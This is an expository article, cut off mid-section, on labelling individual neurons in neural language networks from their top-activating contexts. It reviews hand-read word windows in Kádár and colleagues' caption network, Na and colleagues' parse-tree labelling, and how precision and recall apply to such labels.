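# Explaining neurons in language models from the text that activates them most, by hand and by machine

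## Neurons, activations and the reading of top contexts

A neural network for language is a program that turns text into long lists of numbers and turns those numbers into an output, such as a translation, a topic category or a guess at the next word. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs are good. Nobody writes the network's inner rules, so it can work without anyone knowing what a given part contributes. One way to find out is to pick a single small component, find the pieces of text on which its value is highest, and name what they share. If the top sentences all concern statutes and courts, "legal vocabulary" is a reasonable first guess at what the component detects. In the first text study of this kind, researchers read short word sequences and named the shared features by hand. Later work drew possible names from the parse trees of whole sentences,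 and since 2023 language models have written the names.

### What counts as a neuron

A corpus is a large collection of text. Text enters a network as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, depending on the network. The network passes the tokens through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer below. A neuron, or unit, is a component that outputs a single number, called its activation, for a given piece of text. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, uses "neuron" for one dimension of the output of any part of a network. By this definition, one layer of BERT, a language network from Google, has 768 neurons.

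The definition is loose, and researchers have counted different things as neurons. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) studied a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Their neuron is one entry in the hidden state, and it has a new activation after every word. In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the text. Each filter produces a channel, a row of values with one value per position. Their neuron is a whole channel, which they average over all positions to get one number per sentence.

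*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studies neurons in the transformer, the design behind present-day language models. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block that handles every position in the text separately. A neuron in this block has the activation ReLU(**x** · **k**), where **x** is the list of numbers that represents the text up to that position, **k** is a list of weights learned in training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. For "I love dogs", each neuron has three activations, one each for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) instead uses "neuron" for each of the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special marker token. The paper treats these numbers together as a summary of the sentence, called a sentence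 embedding.

These choices determine what a reader gets to look at. A hidden unit or feed-forward neuron has an activation at each point in the text, so the natural thing to show is the text leading up to that point, often as an n-gram window (the *n* consecutive words that end there). An averaged channel or an embedding dimension has one value for the whole sentence, so a reader cannot tell from it which part of the sentence was responsible. Averaging can also obscure a strong local response, because a channel with one sharp peak in a forty-word sentence can have a lower mean there than in a sentence with several weak matches.

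### The recipe and its origin in image research

Whatever the neuron is, the procedure is much the same:

1. Run a corpus through the network.
2. Store the neuron's activation for every token, sentence beginning or sentence. For a recurrent network with *d* units and a corpus of *n* tokens, the result is a table of *d* rows and *n* columns.
3. Sort each neuron's row from highest to lowest.
4. Read the top contexts, the pieces of text at the head of the list, usually somewhere between ten and a few dozen.
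5. Name the property they share. The property is a concept (a suffix, a grammatical role, a topic), and the name is the neuron's label.
6. Test the label, preferably on held-out text, meaning text that played no part in choosing it.

Sorting contexts from the top assumes that high activations are the important ones, as Kádár and colleagues state. This assumption can fail. Sajjad and colleagues describe a neuron in translation networks with positive activations on present-tense verbs and negative activations on past-tense verbs. Its top contexts would show only the present tense, so a reader would miss the contrast. The list is also limited to text in the corpus, so a neuron that detects recipes will seem to detect something else in a corpus of parliamentary debates.

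The method comes from research on images. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of scene. They ran about 200,000 images through it and kept the images that activated each unit most. To find out which part of an image mattered, they made about 5,000 copies of it, each with a small patch covered in a different position, and recorded how much the activation changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw the top 60 image regions for a unit. They described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme on a six-step scale from simple colours to whole scenes. In each layer, around 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of the images. Some of these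 units picked out lamps, buildings or people, although the training data was labelled only with scenes. Kádár and colleagues named their own text method "top K contexts" after this work.

Image researchers soon automated the naming as well. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) scored every unit against 1,825 visual concepts, using images in which the concepts were already outlined, and gave each unit the concept with the best score. This method doesn't need crowd workers to name the units, but it can only choose names from a fixed list.

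Before anyone applied the sorted lists to text, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) inspected single units in text networks more directly in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. Their networks predicted the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or in the Linux source code, and had memory cells that could hold a value over many steps. They coloured each character of a passage according to one cell's value. One cell started high at the beginning of a line and decayed with every character until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or inside the brackets after an "if", and some were more active the deeper a block of code was indented. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, even though training propagated errors back through only 100.

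Colouring running text shows where a cell's activation rises and falls, which a sorted list of top contexts does not. The top contexts of the line-length cell would all be beginnings of lines, so a reader would probably label it "start of line" and miss the countdown. But someone has to choose the cells and read the passages one by one, and Sajjad and colleagues count subjectivity and poor scaling among the method's main limits.

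### From neuron to concept, or from concept to neuron

Researchers using these methods start with a neuron and try to find what it detects, which Sajjad and colleagues call concept search. In the reverse, which they call neuron search, researchers start with a concept, such as past-tense verbs, mark every instance in a corpus, and rank the neurons by how closely their activations follow the marks. One simple ranking uses each neuron's mean activation over the marked instances.

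Concept search can find concepts nobody thought of because it isn't limited to a fixed list, but a person or a program must then name them. Neuron search needs no naming, but it requires annotated text and finds only the concepts on the annotator's list. Its advantage for testing is that the annotator marks every instance of a concept, such as all the past-tense verbs, including those on which a neuron stays inactive. A reader of top contexts never sees those inactive cases. Both searches examine neurons one at a time and miss concepts that several neurons encode jointly.

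### Phrases and grammatical roles

Programs that look for labels in text need some way of cutting sentences up, and linguistics offers two. Take "John hit the balls", an example from Na and colleagues. A constituency parse tree divides it into nested phrases, which brackets can show:

[John [hit [the balls]]]

The tree contains the four single words and three larger units: "the balls", "hit the balls" and the whole sentence. Each of the seven can serve as a candidate concept, a label for an automatic method to try. "Hit the" is not among them, because no phrase in the tree consists of those two words. A reader could still see that sequence in an n-gram window.

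A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link with a grammatical role, without grouping words into phrases. In "John hit the balls", "John" is the subject of "hit", "balls" is its direct object, "the" is the determiner of "balls", and "hit" is the root, which depends on no other word. These labels can describe some neurons that the phrases in a constituency tree can't. For example, no single phrase describes a neuron that is active on direct objects of every kind, but the label "direct object" does.

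### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose a neuron has the following activations on a corpus of ten sentences, and that anything above 0.5 counts as strongly active.

| Sentence | Activation | Fits "drinks" | Fits "hot drinks" | Fits "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She poured the tea. | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| He drank his tea in silence. | 0.91 | yes | yes | yes |
| Coffee keeps her awake. | 0.84 | yes | yes | no |
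| They shared a pot of cocoa. | 0.78 | yes | yes | no |
| The milk had turned sour. | 0.12 | yes | no | no |
| He ordered a beer. | 0.10 | yes | no | no |
| Lemonade stained the cloth. | 0.06 | yes | no | no |
| The wine came from Spain. | 0.04 | yes | no | no |
| The train left at noon. | 0.02 | no | no | no |
| Snow covered the road. | 0.00 | no | no | no |

Write *A* for the set of sentences on which the neuron is strongly active and *C* for the set that fits the label. Then

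recall = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|  precision = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

Recall is the share of the neuron's strong activations that the label covers. Precision is the share of text fitting the label that strongly activates the neuron. "Hot drinks" scores 4/4 on both. "Drinks" is too broad. Its recall is 4/4, but the neuron is strongly active on only four of the eight sentences that fit it, so its precision is 4/8. "Tea" is too narrow, with a precision of 2/2 and a recall of 2/4. If the neuron were also strongly active on the sentence about the train, it would be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated concepts, and the recall of "hot drinks" would drop to 4/5.

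If a reader sees only the top four contexts, both labels fit perfectly, because all four mention a hot drink. The sentences about milk, beer, lemonade and wine, which would count against the broad label, are further down the list. Checking a label against top contexts measures only its recall, |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|, which does not take the size of *C* into account. The label "English sentences" would therefore have perfect recall for every neuron in the network. A very short list is even worse, because "tea" also fits the top two contexts perfectly.

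In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) generalized this point and tested it on neurons from image and language networks. They took a correct label and doubled the set of inputs counted as fitting it by adding random ones, which should lower any sensible score. Recall fell for none of the neurons. When they instead removed a random half of the fitting inputs, precision fell for fewer than half of the neurons. Scores that combine the two kinds of error did much better. One is intersection over union, |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|. In the table, it is 1 for "hot drinks" and 0.5 for both rival labels.

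*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a label as a prediction of which text will activate the neuron. If the label is "years between 2000 and 2003", it loses precision when the neuron is inactive on "2001" and recall when the neuron is active on "pizza". Finding precision errors requires text chosen because it fits the label, regardless of whether it activates the neuron. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, while others count only the highest few per cent, and the scores depend on that choice.

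Papers also use the terms "precision" and "recall" differently. Zhou and colleagues report the share of top images that fit the theme and call it precision, but in the terms used here it is recall. They measure how well the unit would serve as a detector of the concept, whereas Huang and colleagues measure how well the label predicts the unit.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that the images that activate a unit most can be a very misleading guide to what it detects. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, they examined a unit for which 59 of the top 60 images show monarch butterflies, a precision of 98 per cent for the label "monarch butterfly". The image set held 1,241 monarchs, so recall at that cut-off is about 5 per cent, though a perfect monarch detector would score about the same with only 60 images. The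 lower-ranked images are stronger evidence against the label. The unit's activation is exactly zero on 72 of the monarch pictures, and when Gale and colleagues lowered the cut-off far enough to include most of the monarchs, more than 99 per cent of the images above it showed something else.

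## Word windows named by hand: hidden units in an image-caption network

In 2016 Kádár and colleagues adapted the top-images method to text, using a recurrent network trained on photo captions. They removed most of this material from the December 2017 journal version, so the lists of top contexts and most of the labels appear only in the preprint.

### One set of captions, two tasks

*Learning language through pictures* (Chrupała, Kádár and Alishahi, 2015) presents Imaginet, a network designed to learn what words mean from captioned photographs. It is trained on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five captions each. Imaginet turns each word of a caption into a list of 1,024 numbers and feeds this list to two parallel recurrent networks, the textual pathway and the visual pathway, each with its own hidden state of 1,024 units.

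The textual pathway predicts the next word after every word of the caption. The visual pathway predicts only at the end of the caption, and its targets are 4,096 numbers that a separate image classifier has computed from the photograph, which is never itself an input.

Both pathways are gated recurrent units (GRUs), a kind of recurrent network that can keep old values. The hidden state after word *t* is

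**h**ₜ = (1 − **z**ₜ) ⊙ **h**ₜ₋₁ + **z**ₜ ⊙ **h̃**ₜ

where **h̃**ₜ is a candidate state computed from the current word and the previous state, **z**ₜ is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If a unit's gate is near 0, the unit keeps its old value. If the gate is near 1, the candidate replaces it. The visual pathway needs this ability more than the textual one. Its only target comes at the end of the caption, as Chrupała and colleagues point out, so anything useful in the first few words has to survive in the hidden state until then.

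The two pathways use the same captions and word vectors but have different tasks, so any systematic difference between their units should come from the task.

### Sorting the rows and reading the lists

Kádár and colleagues trained the network on one part of MS-COCO and ran the captions of another part, the validation set, through it. In the journal version, the validation captions describe 5,000 photographs and contain about 260,000 words. For each unit, the researchers kept the 20 positions with the highest activations, fewer than one position in ten thousand. They then looked at the word at each position and the words just before it, in windows of three or five words.

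These are some of the three-word windows:

| Pathway | Windows from the top of the list | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | cords and cables; and a laptop; camera parts and; cables on it | home electronics |
| Visual | three teddy bears; teddy bears posing; bears sitting next | teddy bears |
| Visual | salad with broccoli; bowl with meat; with noodles corn | food |
| Textual | engine car traveling; other cars driving; with passengers driving | a vehicle, then a verb of movement |
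| Textual | food on a; broccoli on a; tomatoes on a | food, then "on a" |
| Textual | on the shore; at the end; on the floor | a preposition, "the", a place |

Kádár and colleagues describe only the electronics and vehicle patterns in words and list the others without description, so the remaining descriptions in the table are the obvious ones. The visual units in the table respond to topics, regardless of word order. The textual units respond to templates in which one kind of word follows another, which makes sense for a pathway that has to predict the next word.

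Five-word windows showed longer templates in the textual pathway. One set includes "a dog sticking his head", "a dog pokes his head" and "white cat sticking his head", but also "with a long tail perched", which has an animal's body part and a verb but doesn't describe a head sticking out.

The electronics label is also open to question. Kádár and colleagues write that all 20 of the unit's three-word windows contain words related to home electronics. But its top five-word windows include "such as beads and cords" and "cell phone calculator and gum". A label like "assorted small objects" would fit these at least as well, and the list gives no basis for choosing between the two labels.

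### Letting a classifier choose the units

Kádár and colleagues had lists for more than two thousand units, and for part of the study they used classifiers to choose which ones to read. They ran a dependency parser over the captions to label each word's grammatical role. Then, for each pathway, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to predict the role of the current word.

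The classifier's inputs were the activations of all the hidden units at that word and a set of features recording the word itself, the words shortly before it and the sequences they form. For "dog" in "the nice dog", these features included "dog", "nice", "the", "nice dog" and "the nice dog", each with its position. Kádár and colleagues reasoned that the word features would capture everything the recent words reveal, so a unit would get a large weight only if it added other information. For each role, they took the five units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and read their top contexts.

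Some of the units respond to several words with the same role. The windows that most activate a textual unit for possessives end in "his", "her" and "their". A visual unit for conjunctions activates strongly on both "and" and "or", and one for auxiliary verbs activates strongly on "is" and "are".

Other units seem to respond to a single word. All four windows printed for the textual unit for adverbial modifiers end in "very", and all four for the visual unit for numerals end in "two". Kádár and colleagues acknowledge that some units seem to offer only lexical cues. This is a problem for their reasoning, because the classifier already had "very" and "two" among its word features. A likely explanation is that logistic regression can divide the weight between two inputs that carry the same information, in which case a large weight does not prove that the unit adds anything. Comparing the classifier's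 accuracy with and without the activations would be a more direct test, but the preprint does not do this.

### Units that stay active for the next word

The regression also found units whose top contexts end one word early. In "tables and chairs", "chairs" is a conjunct, the second item joined by "and". One of the visual units with the largest weights for conjuncts is most active on the "and" before the conjunct. Its top contexts include "greenery and", "colored circles and" and "wooden furniture and".

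Kádár and colleagues infer that the unit's activation is still high on the next word, where the classifier uses it to recognize the conjunct. They draw the same conclusion about a visual unit for objects of prepositions, whose top contexts include "several bunches of", "has trays of" and "in front of". The gate in the GRU makes this carry-over possible, and it would be useful in the visual pathway.

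The inference depends on the sign of the weight, though. A unit that is high on "and" and drops on the next word could have a large negative weight, because its high value would be good evidence that the current word is *not* a conjunct. Kádár and colleagues selected units by the absolute value of the weight, so their selection could have included such a unit. It would have the same top contexts but carry nothing forward to the next word. Averaging the unit's activations over all words that follow "and" would distinguish the two cases.

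Better evidence comes from plots of single visual units over whole captions, similar to the coloured passages of Karpathy and colleagues. Two of the plotted captions show units that respond to words on a topic and stay highly active until the caption ends. Another unit responds to a number followed by a word for a person. A fourth is moderately active on one food and much more active when a second food is also mentioned. In one caption, this unit's activation rises a little on "broccoli", falls during "on a", rises again on "plate" and "with", and peaks on "potatoes". The plots show that activations can last for several words, but they cannot show how common this is, because Kádár and colleagues chose units that looked interesting and plotted only captions on which a unit's activation was in its highest tenth.

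### Comparing the pathways with mutual information

Kádár and colleagues also compared the pathways without reading any lists. They had already measured how much each word matters to the final hidden state by deleting it. The omission score of word *i* in sentence *S* is

omission(*i*, *S*) = 1 − cos(**h**(*S*), **h**(*S* without word *i*))

where **h** is the hidden state at the end of the sentence and cos measures how similar two lists of numbers are in direction. For "a baby sits on a bed laughing with a laptop computer open", deleting "baby" changed the visual state a great deal. The photograph that best matched the network's prediction was then of a grown man on a bed. Across the captions, the visual pathway was sensitive mostly to nouns, while the textual pathway was sensitive to nearly every kind of word.

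This suggested that the units of the visual pathway should follow particular words and those of the textual pathway should follow grammatical patterns. To test the idea, Kádár and colleagues used mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They divided each unit's activations into 20 bins, each holding 5 per cent of the word positions. For a unit with binned activation *A* and a context *C*, the mutual information is

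I(*A*; *C*) = Σₐ Σ_c p(*a*, *c*) log [ p(*a*, *c*) / (p(*a*) p(*c*)) ]

Here p(*a*, *c*) is the share of positions where the activation is in bin *a* and the context is *c*. The context is either the last one, two or three words or the last one, two or three dependency labels, which makes six types of context.

Suppose one context accounts for 5 per cent of all positions. If the unit's activation is independent of the context, a twentieth of these positions fall in the top bin, so p(*a*, *c*) is 0.05 × 0.05 and the logarithm is zero. If the context fills the top bin exactly, p(*a*, *c*) is 0.05 and the term is 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 with natural logarithms. A context that fills the bottom bin exactly adds just as much. Words on which a unit is reliably low therefore also raise the mutual information, even though they never appear among the unit's top contexts.

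For each type of context, Kádár and colleagues took the median score of all units in each pathway and computed the logarithm of the textual median divided by the visual median. They repeated the calculation on 5,000 random bootstrap resamples to see how much the result varied. At every window length, the log ratio was higher for dependency labels than for words, and the two bootstrap distributions did not overlap. Compared with the visual units, the textual units are thus more closely tied to grammatical patterns than to particular words.

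In the journal version, Kádár and colleagues added a separate language model that was not trained on an image task. Its scores were very similar to those of the textual pathway, and this time the distributions for words and dependency labels overlapped. The visual units therefore seem to differ because of the task of predicting images.

The pathway comparison is the study's best-supported finding about units, but it has limits. A three-word sequence that occurs only once must fall into a single bin, which the formula treats as a perfect association. This inflates the scores of word trigrams, many of which are rare. Taking the ratio of two pathways on the same captions should cancel much of the inflation, and Kádár and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores across types of context. The dependency labels come from a parser that makes mistakes, such as treating "zebra" in "zebra browsing"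 as a modifier instead of the subject. The comparison also uses a median over all the units in a pathway, so it does not label individual units.

### What a short window hides

A hidden unit's activation can depend on every word since the start of the caption, but the reader sees only three or five of them. With three-word windows, the list about animals would read "sticking his head", "pokes his head" and "sticking its head". The dogs and the cat would be missing, and "head" would seem to explain the unit fully. In the broccoli caption, the unit peaks on "potatoes", so its five-word window is "on a plate with potatoes". The first food falls one word before the window, so a reader who saw only those five words would have no reason to suspect that the unit responds to combinations of foods.

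With longer windows, it is harder to tell which shared feature activates the unit. The windows about dogs share an animal, a verb, a possessive and the word "head", and any of these could be the cause. Captions make this worse because many of them describe similar scenes in similar words.

The windows also end at the word where the activation was recorded, but the pattern they share may lie in the text that follows. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) give a clear example in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*. They used the same method on a network that predicts English text one character at a time, and printed up to 13 characters before each peak. The top contexts of one unit end in "inform", "concentra", "accommoda" and "introdu". These strings have no ending in common, but each can continue with a form of the suffix "-ion".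 The reader has to supply the missing letters, as with the missing noun after "greenery and".

One remedy is to measure how much of the input a unit uses. Zhou and colleagues did this for images by covering small patches. In the last convolutional stage of their scene network, a unit could in principle depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but the part that affected its activation was only about 72 pixels wide on average. Kádár and colleagues could have done something similar for text, because computing their omission score already involves deleting words one at a time, but they applied it only to the whole hidden state, not to single units.

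### How well the labels were checked

Kádár and colleagues read the lists themselves. They report no second reader, no measure of agreement and no random control. Zhou and colleagues, whose image study inspired this work, used a stricter method. They gave their lists of images to outside workers and added three images with strongly negative scores to each list. Workers could submit their answers only if they had marked these three as misfits.

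The selection of units is also hard to judge. The two tables in the preprint show lists for at most 20 units, out of 2,048 if the pathways had their original size, and the preprint gives no count of the units whose lists made no sense. According to the text, the printed three-word windows are each unit's top five, but according to the table's caption they come from the top 20, so someone may have picked the clearest. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez, by contrast, report that they could recognize a pattern by eye in about 40 of the 256 units in their network, or 16 per cent.

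Some descriptions do not fit the lists printed beside them. For a textual unit associated with objects of prepositions, Kádár and colleagues write that all 20 top contexts consist of a preposition, a determiner and an object related to the outdoors. Most of the printed examples, such as "at a baseball" and "on a grass", fit if the reader supplies the next noun, but the first one listed, "a table covered", does not.

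A similar problem appears in the journal version, which prints the top five contexts of the unit most strongly associated with dependency trigrams in each network. Kádár and colleagues describe all three units as responding to something like an animate subject or main word followed by a participle or a prepositional phrase, and note that only two of the five visual windows clearly fit. The windows from the separate language model fit even less well. They are "cookie attached to", "people sitting in", "purses sitting on", "desserts sitting next" and "and talks on". Only "people" is animate, and the parser labelled none of the words as a subject or the root of the sentence. "Something attached to or sitting somewhere" would be a better label for four of the five, and a second reader could have quickly caught the mismatch.

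The printed lists are enough to show that both of these descriptions fail on recall. Kádár and colleagues never tested the precision of any label. The parser had already tagged the captions, so they could easily have collected every mention of a vehicle followed by a verb of movement and checked how often the vehicle unit was active. They also didn't set any unit to zero to find out whether the network's predictions depended on it.

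Kementchedjhieva and Lopez had a unit that peaked at the ends of words. It could be recognizing a complete, familiar string or predicting that a space comes next, and a list of the text that activated it most couldn't show which. They therefore computed the correlation between the unit's activation and the probability the network gave to a space, over the entire training set. The correlation was only 0.08, which counts heavily against the second explanation.

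The corpus can also mislead a reader. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) rebuilt Imaginet and compared the best five-word window in the corpus with a five-word input constructed to activate a given neuron. They gave each of the five positions a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, adjusted these to raise the neuron's activation, and gradually sharpened them until each position held one word. The resulting strings are not sentences, but they activated the neurons more strongly than the best corpus windows did.

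One of their examples is the output neuron that the textual pathway uses to predict the word "race". The corpus window that activated it most, at 9.45, was "finish line at a horse", so a reader would conclude that the neuron responds to horse racing. The constructed input reached 13.32 and combined words for horse riding with "motocycles". The corpus search had not revealed that the neuron also responds to motorcycle racing.

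Poerner and colleagues also found that function words such as "a" and "and" are common in the visual pathway's corpus windows but rare in the inputs constructed for it. They appear in the corpus windows because captions are grammatical, and the visual pathway seems largely to ignore them. This is a reason to be cautious when interpreting visual units that peak on "of" or "and", but it doesn't refute those interpretations. Poerner and colleagues constructed inputs for output neurons and for groups of hidden units, but not for single hidden units, because these reach their maximum too easily. That is also a problem for sorted lists, since the order of the top 20 means little if many contexts come close to the maximum.

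### The journal version and the survey

The journal version leaves out the section on top contexts, including the lists about electronics and dogs, the logistic regression and the units that carry information forward. It keeps the omission scores and the mutual-information comparison, and examines top contexts for only a few units, most of them chosen by their mutual-information scores. Its discussion still includes the claim that each network contains specialized units tuned to both lexical and structural patterns, though the preprint gives much more evidence for this. The corresponding chapter of Kádár's dissertation, *Learning visually grounded and multilingual representations* (2019), has the same section headings as the journal version.

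In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues write that the study extracted the top 20 five-word contexts for each neuron and identified the concepts by hand. This is a fair summary of the preprint, except that it omits the three-word windows that make up the main table. But they cite the journal version, which doesn't include the procedure. They also incorrectly call the network's task image captioning, when Imaginet receives the caption and predicts features of the image. Their comparison of methods lists the study as needing a human and no labelled data. That is true of the sorted lists, but the regression and half of the mutual-information comparison depend on grammatical labels from a parser.

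## Parse-tree phrases as automatic labels: units in translation and classification networks

A computer can quickly sort a unit's activations, but a person still has to read the resulting list. Kádár and colleagues had lists for about two thousand units. Na and colleagues wanted to label more than 64,000, so they used a program instead of a reader. The program collects words and phrases from the sentences that most activate a unit, feeds each one into the network on its own, and keeps the three that activate the unit most strongly.

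The labels come from the training text, not from a fixed list like the one Bau and colleagues used for images. Any phrase, word or part of a word can become a label if it appears in one of the sentences that activate the unit most.

### Seven networks that read characters

Na and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network on each of seven datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Network | Layers studied | Units per layer |
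|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | sort news items into four topics | VDCNN | 4 | 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| DBpedia | sort descriptions into 14 types, such as film or village | VDCNN | 4 | 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Yelp Reviews | separate positive from negative reviews | VDCNN | 4 | 64, 128, 256, 512 |
| Europarl | translate parliamentary debates from English to German | ByteNet | 15 | 1,024 |
| WMT news text | translate from English to German | ByteNet | 15 | 1,024 |
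| WMT news text | translate from English to French | ByteNet | 15 | 1,024 |
| WMT news text | translate from English to Czech | ByteNet | 15 | 1,024 |

VDCNN, a "very deep" convolutional network, assigns a text to a category. ByteNet's encoder processes the English sentence, and its decoder produces the translation. Na and colleagues examined only the encoder, because earlier research had found that the layers nearest the output specialize in producing the answer. Each VDCNN has 960 units in the layers they studied and each ByteNet encoder has 15,360, so the seven networks have 64,320 in total.

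Both designs receive text as a string of characters. A filter in VDCNN covers three positions at a time, so a unit near the input depends on only a few neighbouring characters. Units in higher layers combine the outputs of lower ones, so they depend on longer stretches of text.

### From ten sentences to three labels

For each unit, the procedure has seven steps:

1. Run every training sentence through the network. For unit *u* and sentence *s*, average the activation *A* over all positions *l* in the text: aᵤ(*s*) = (1/*Z*) Σₗ Aᵤˡ(*s*), where *Z* is a normalizing constant.
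2. Keep the ten sentences with the highest averages.
3. Run a constituency parser on the ten sentences and take the text under every node of every tree as a candidate concept.
4. Split each word into parts with a morphology tool, and add the parts to the candidates.
5. Repeat each candidate until the text is as long as the average training sentence.
6. Run this replicated text through the network. The unit's mean activation on it is the candidate's degree of alignment: DoA(*u*, *c*) = aᵤ(*r*), where *r* is the replicated text of candidate *c*.
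7. Keep the three candidates with the highest degree of alignment as the unit's labels.

The parse tree of "John hit the balls" gives seven candidates, and the morphology tool adds "ball" and "s". Suppose a unit has the following invented activations on the nine replicated texts.

| Candidate | Replicated text | Degree of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| hit | hit hit hit hit hit … | 0.71 |
| hit the balls | hit the balls hit the balls … | 0.58 |
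| balls | balls balls balls balls … | 0.49 |
| ball | ball ball ball ball … | 0.46 |
| John hit the balls | John hit the balls John hit … | 0.44 |
| the balls | the balls the balls … | 0.33 |
| the | the the the the the … | 0.06 |
| John | John John John John … | 0.05 |
| s | s s s s s s s s … | 0.02 |

If this were the only sentence, the labels would be "hit", "hit the balls" and "balls". In a real run, phrases from the other nine top sentences are also candidates. One of them might be "kicked", with a degree of alignment of 0.68, which would replace "balls" as a label.

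The parser mainly keeps the list of candidates short and readable. A 20-word sentence contains 210 runs of consecutive words, but its parse tree has at most 39 nodes with different text. The method does not use the tree after this step.

Na and colleagues point out that their method needs no additional labelled data, and Sajjad and colleagues list it as scalable, unsupervised and free of human involvement. This is true of the steps above, but the parser learned from sentences that linguists had bracketed by hand. In a language without such sentences, the method would have to do without phrases or get them from another source.

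### Words instead of categories

A constituency parser also gives every node a grammatical category, such as "noun phrase" for "the balls" and "verb phrase" for "hit the balls". Na and colleagues discard these categories and keep only the words. A unit that is active on any kind of verb phrase would therefore get three particular verb phrases as labels, and a person would have to notice that all three are verb phrases.

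For one unit, the program returned "should", "would", "not" and "can". All but "not" are modal verbs. The five printed top sentences, including "That would not be democratic" and "Europe cannot and must not tolerate this", are all objections, and each contains both a modal verb and a negation. The unit could be responding to modal verbs, to negation, to the two together or to a tone of disapproval.

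We cannot tell which of these readings is right from the activations on replicated text, because the program tests each candidate by itself. It also cannot test "would not", because parsers usually attach "would", "not" and "be democratic" side by side to the same node, so no node covers "would not" alone. A reader looking at short word windows would have seen that sequence at once.

Another unit has the labels "legal", "law" and "legislative". They fit four of its five printed sentences, but the fifth, "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", contains none of them. A person might label all five "regulation". That word is not in any of the printed sentences, so the program could not have produced it as a label unless it occurs in one of the other five top sentences.

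Na and colleagues argue that some units respond to a shared meaning or grammatical role, not just to spelling. For example, one unit in the last encoder layer of ByteNet has the labels "what", "who" and "where", and another has "sure", "know" and "aware". A unit in the lowest VDCNN layer has the labels "1999", "1969" and "1992", which they interpret as years.

Only "sure", "know" and "aware" are strong evidence, because these three words share no sequence of letters. The question words all begin with "wh" and the years all begin with "19", so in a network that reads characters, either unit could be responding to those two characters. This is especially likely for the years, because that unit is in the lowest layer, where units depend on very little text. Replicating "whale" and "white", or "1845" and "19 per cent", would have been an easy way to test this.

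### Why the candidates are repeated

Na and colleagues tried four other ways of scoring candidates before they settled on replicated text. All four favoured long phrases, and the paper describes why each one failed.

One was pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(*u*, *c*) = log [ p(*u*, *c*) / (p(*u*) p(*c*)) ]

Here p(*u*) is the share of training sentences in the unit's top ten, p(*c*) is the share that contain the candidate, and p(*u*, *c*) is the share for which both are true. The printed definition of p(*u*, *c*) divides by ten instead of by the number of training sentences, but this multiplies every ratio by the same constant and does not change the ranking.

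Suppose there are 100,000 training sentences, and a word occurs in 2,000 of them and in six of the unit's top ten. It is in 60 per cent of the top sentences and 2 per cent of all sentences, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 0.6 / 0.02 = 30. A long phrase that occurs only once, in one of the top ten, is in 10 per cent of the top sentences and 0.001 per cent of all sentences, so its ratio is 0.1 / 0.00001 = 10,000.

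The word is much better evidence of what the unit responds to, but the phrase scores much higher. No candidate can score above 10,000 here, and every candidate that occurs only in the top ten sentences reaches that maximum. The full text of each top sentence is also a candidate, so unless the corpus contains duplicates, all ten sentences would tie for the best label. Na and colleagues noticed the problem because long phrases ranked highest even in the lowest layers, where a unit cannot depend on so much text.

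They also tried occlusion, similar to how Zhou and colleagues covered patches of images. In each top sentence, they replaced a candidate with meaningless characters and measured how far the activation fell. But replacing "hit the ball" also removes "hit". If the activation falls by 0.30 without "hit" and by 0.32 without "hit the ball", the phrase gets the higher score, although "hit" accounts for nearly all of the effect.

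A third measure, inclusion selectivity, uses the mean activation on all training sentences that contain the candidate. If a phrase occurs once, in a sentence with an activation of 0.9, its mean is 0.9. A word that occurs in 2,000 sentences will have a much lower mean, because the rest of the sentence often does little to activate the unit. Like other scores based on differences in mean activation, inclusion selectivity therefore favours labels that are too narrow. Na and colleagues note that a very large corpus would reduce the error, but they consider this impractical because every candidate would have to occur often enough for a reliable mean.

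Finally, they fed the network a single copy of each candidate. Long phrases again did better, because they contain more text that can activate the unit.

Repeating the candidates to a common length removes this advantage and penalizes phrases padded with irrelevant words. If a unit responds only to "hit", repeating "hit" activates it at every word, while repeating "hit the balls" activates it at only one word in three. A phrase can outrank its parts only if the unit responds more strongly to the combination. However, the repeated text is unlike anything in the network's training data, whereas occlusion and inclusion selectivity both start from real sentences.

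### Testing the labels

To check the labels, Na and colleagues defined a score called concept selectivity:

Sel(*u*) = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (max aᵤ(*s*) − min aᵤ(*s*))

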